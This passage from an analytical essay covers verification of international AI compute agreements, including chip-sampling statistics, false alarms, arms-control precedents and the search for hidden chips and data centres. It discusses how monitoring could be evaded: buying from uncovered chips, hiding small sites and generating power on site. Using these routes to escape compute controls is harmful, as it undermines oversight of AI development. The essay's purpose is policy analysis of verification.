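Inspectors can achieve a high chance of detection without checking every chip. Suppose 100 of an owner's 10,000 chips are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being present, so the chance that 300 checks find nothing wrong is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspectors will therefore find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time.

This result depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total. If 1 per cent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would work just as well. But if only 10 of the 10,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need about 2,600 checks to reach 95 per cent. If they instead checked a new sample of 300 every month, their chance would reach about 84 per cent after six months, but by then the buyer would have had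 the missing chips for half a year.

The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips will be sampled or pass off a replica as a working chip. It also assumes that the list of chips is complete, because a sample drawn from a list of 10,000 cannot reveal another 500 that the owner never declared.

### When most alarms are false

Timed location checks can cover every connected chip, but chips also stop responding because of harmless faults. Suppose a verifier monitors a million chips. In one month, 0.1 per cent of them stop responding because of such faults, and smugglers move another 200. The verifier receives about 1,200 alerts, and only one in six indicates a diversion, even though the system has detected every diversion. At that rate, the verifier would receive 14,400 alerts a year, nearly eight times the number of end-use checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security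 made worldwide in fiscal year 2025.

Waiting a week before acting can remove many false alarms, but it also gives smugglers an extra week. If 90 per cent of 1,000 faulty chips reconnect in that time and none of 200 smuggled chips do, 100 faulty chips and 200 smuggled ones remain, so two in three alerts are then real. A group of 72 chips that disconnect together from one rack deserves more attention than 72 scattered faults, although a power cut can also disconnect a whole rack.

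False alarms weaken deterrence because a smuggler fears a proven violation more than an alert. If the checks flag 95 per cent of diversions, officials follow up half the alerts, and half of those inquiries produce evidence good enough to act on, then *p* is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24 per cent. The penalty needed to outweigh the $8 million gain rises from $8.4 million to about $34 million. Hiring more investigators might therefore deter more smuggling than improving the chip.

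The one-in-six figure also depends on how many real diversions there are, which the verifier does not know. Five alerts in six would be real if there were 5,000 diversions, but only about one in 500 if there were two. A suspicious official and a trusting one can therefore both calculate correctly and still draw opposite conclusions from the same silent chip. Krass describes a similar problem with mobile missiles. One side opens randomly chosen shelters so that the other's satellites can count the launchers inside, and the same count can statistically support both compliance and cheating.

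More monitoring may not resolve suspicion. In an experiment that Krass recounts, student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another. Both workers produced the same amount, yet nearly all the supervisors trusted the unwatched one more, because the other might have worked only when watched.

### How much verification is enough

During the SALT negotiations, American governments called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because it could escape detection only if its cheating was too small to matter militarily.

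Some critics argued that every violation mattered, because a state might use small ones to test the other side's resolve. Detecting small violations requires more sensitive monitoring, which also produces more false alarms. Other critics wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating anywhere. They often pointed out, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass objects that this is true by definition and that no evidence could satisfy people who reason this way.

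Krass preferred Brown's standard but recognised that it was hard to defend in public. Under one proposal, a ban on making nuclear explosive material would have counted as adequately verifiable if inspectors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Adding one per cent a year would hardly have changed the military balance, but the material was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that a president who accepted this would probably be on the front page of the New York Times.

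The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, this meant that the United States should also detect violations that had no military importance but might need a political response. In practice, officials defended treaties much as before. Nitze's test for the INF Treaty was again whether the United States could detect militarily significant cheating in time.

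The treaty's opponents focused on the number of SS-20s, the main Soviet missile it banned. The Soviet Union declared 650. A February 1988 newspaper report in the CIA file put the CIA's latest estimate at 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency's at 1,000 to 1,200. Inspectors could watch the declared missiles being destroyed, but that would not show whether there were others. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, told senators that he did not know whether the Soviet Union had hidden missiles, but that any it had would soon become unreliable without tests. This was a reasonable military answer, but it could not satisfy a senator who regarded even one hidden missile as a breach of faith.

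The same disagreement could arise over chips. At the speed assumed earlier, the 200 smuggled chips in the false-alarm example would take about four years to perform 10²⁵ operations. An official using Brown's standard might tolerate that loss, but a prosecutor enforcing export licences would not. Even that official would need to know whether 200 chips smuggled this month and another 200 smuggled the next were going to the same building.

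A verifier's standard also depends on whom it is checking. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a warhead treaty with no verification provisions. The US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, explained that neither side had an interest in evading it, so *G* in the formula was close to zero. DeSutter (2010), in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, argued that Russia's record of violations called for strict checks, and that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, judged New START effectively verifiable, partly because relations had improved and the United States knew Russia's forces much better than it had in the Cold War. Russia's later suspension of the treaty supports DeSutter's distrust, but it was an open refusal to co-operate and does not show that inspections had missed hidden weapons.

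### After detection

In his 1961 Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?", Iklé wanted a response that went beyond restoring the military balance, and the formula shows why. If the only penalty for an $8 million sale were the loss of the gain, a smuggler facing a 95 per cent chance of detection would still expect a profit of $400,000. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

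Iklé expected violators to try to escape punishment as well as detection. They could exploit the weaknesses of international organisations or wait for world opinion to move on. The injured state might also hesitate to punish them because it had other policies to protect.

Detection has sometimes led a country to correct a violation. According to Thielmann, the Soviet Union dismantled a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after the United States had pressed its case in negotiations and in public. The naval treaties between the world wars limited the tonnage of warships, but Japan and Germany built ships well above their allowed tonnage. There was no reliable way to check tonnage, and the other parties lacked the resolve to enforce the limits.

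American intelligence detected Russia's 9M729 missile, but nothing the United States did afterwards persuaded Russia to give it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Obama administration raised its concerns in meetings from 2013 and called a session of the treaty's compliance commission in 2016. Russia repeatedly denied any violation and deployed several battalions with the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the treaty had become vulnerable because its inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. Inspections might have produced evidence that the United States could share more easily, but it had found the missile without them.

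Such cases make it harder to say whether verification deters cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that it had not deterred Soviet violations, many of them militarily significant, and cited a new long-range missile and missile-tracking radars. Krass concluded that verification deters significant secret violations but does little to stop a state from exploiting ambiguous wording or slightly exceeding limits to test the other side's reaction. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a state that builds a huge radar within sight of satellites is not relying on secrecy. Better sensors would not have stopped it, though clearer wording or a more credible penalty might have.

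The United States can penalize a chip buyer by refusing the next shipment, without having to persuade allies or the United Nations. The threat would weaken if Huawei or another foreign maker could offer buyers a good substitute.

### Chips that nobody is checking

Some older chips lack the features that these checks need, and owners may not have declared all their chips. Partial coverage helps less than the share of chips covered suggests. If 70 per cent of chips have a location check, a smuggler who knows which ones do can buy from the other 30 per cent.

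Koopmanschap and Barten, in their July 2026 comparison of proposals for international AI agreements, divide the task into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape:** chips at monitored sites must not break the agreement.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips must go only to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

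The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the total, or about three million chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could reduce the number of unexplained chips to around a million, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

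They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites can usually recognise a site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look increasingly ordinary. The last two columns of this table use the speed per chip assumed earlier:

| H100 chips | Power use | What an outsider could see | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
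|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | About 8 years | 289 days |

Proposed agreements set strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden container of 100 chips would pose little danger if the limit were 10²⁵, but it could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in less than ten months. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a dangerous model, which would push governments towards lower limits.

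Electricity records also help less at this scale. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the container. An owner could also keep even a large installation out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site.

The 10,000-chip boundary is uncertain. It rests on one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the study did not involve owners who were trying to hide theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and suggest whistleblower programmes as another way to find one.

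New chips would probably be easier to track than existing ones, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed. If it worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only when an agreement began.

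Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about monitored sites is harder to accept. They assume that inspectors, cameras, power sensors, devices in the chips and repeated calculations could together prevent violations there, but operation meters and guarantee processors still lack working prototypes, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of the problem remain unsolved. Their fallback is to cut power to the whole site and keep checking that it stays off. This would stop hidden training but also every lawful use of the chips, so the verifier would be making up for weak evidence with a very broad restriction.

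A regulator could order a domestic company to shut down a site, but a rival state could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on, much as Russia stopped co-operating with New START. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after a violation.

The ranking describes how each task changes as the limit falls, so it does not show which task is hardest now. If the limit were high enough that only very large sites mattered, governments could probably find most of the relevant buildings, but they would still have no reliable way to show what the chips inside had computed.
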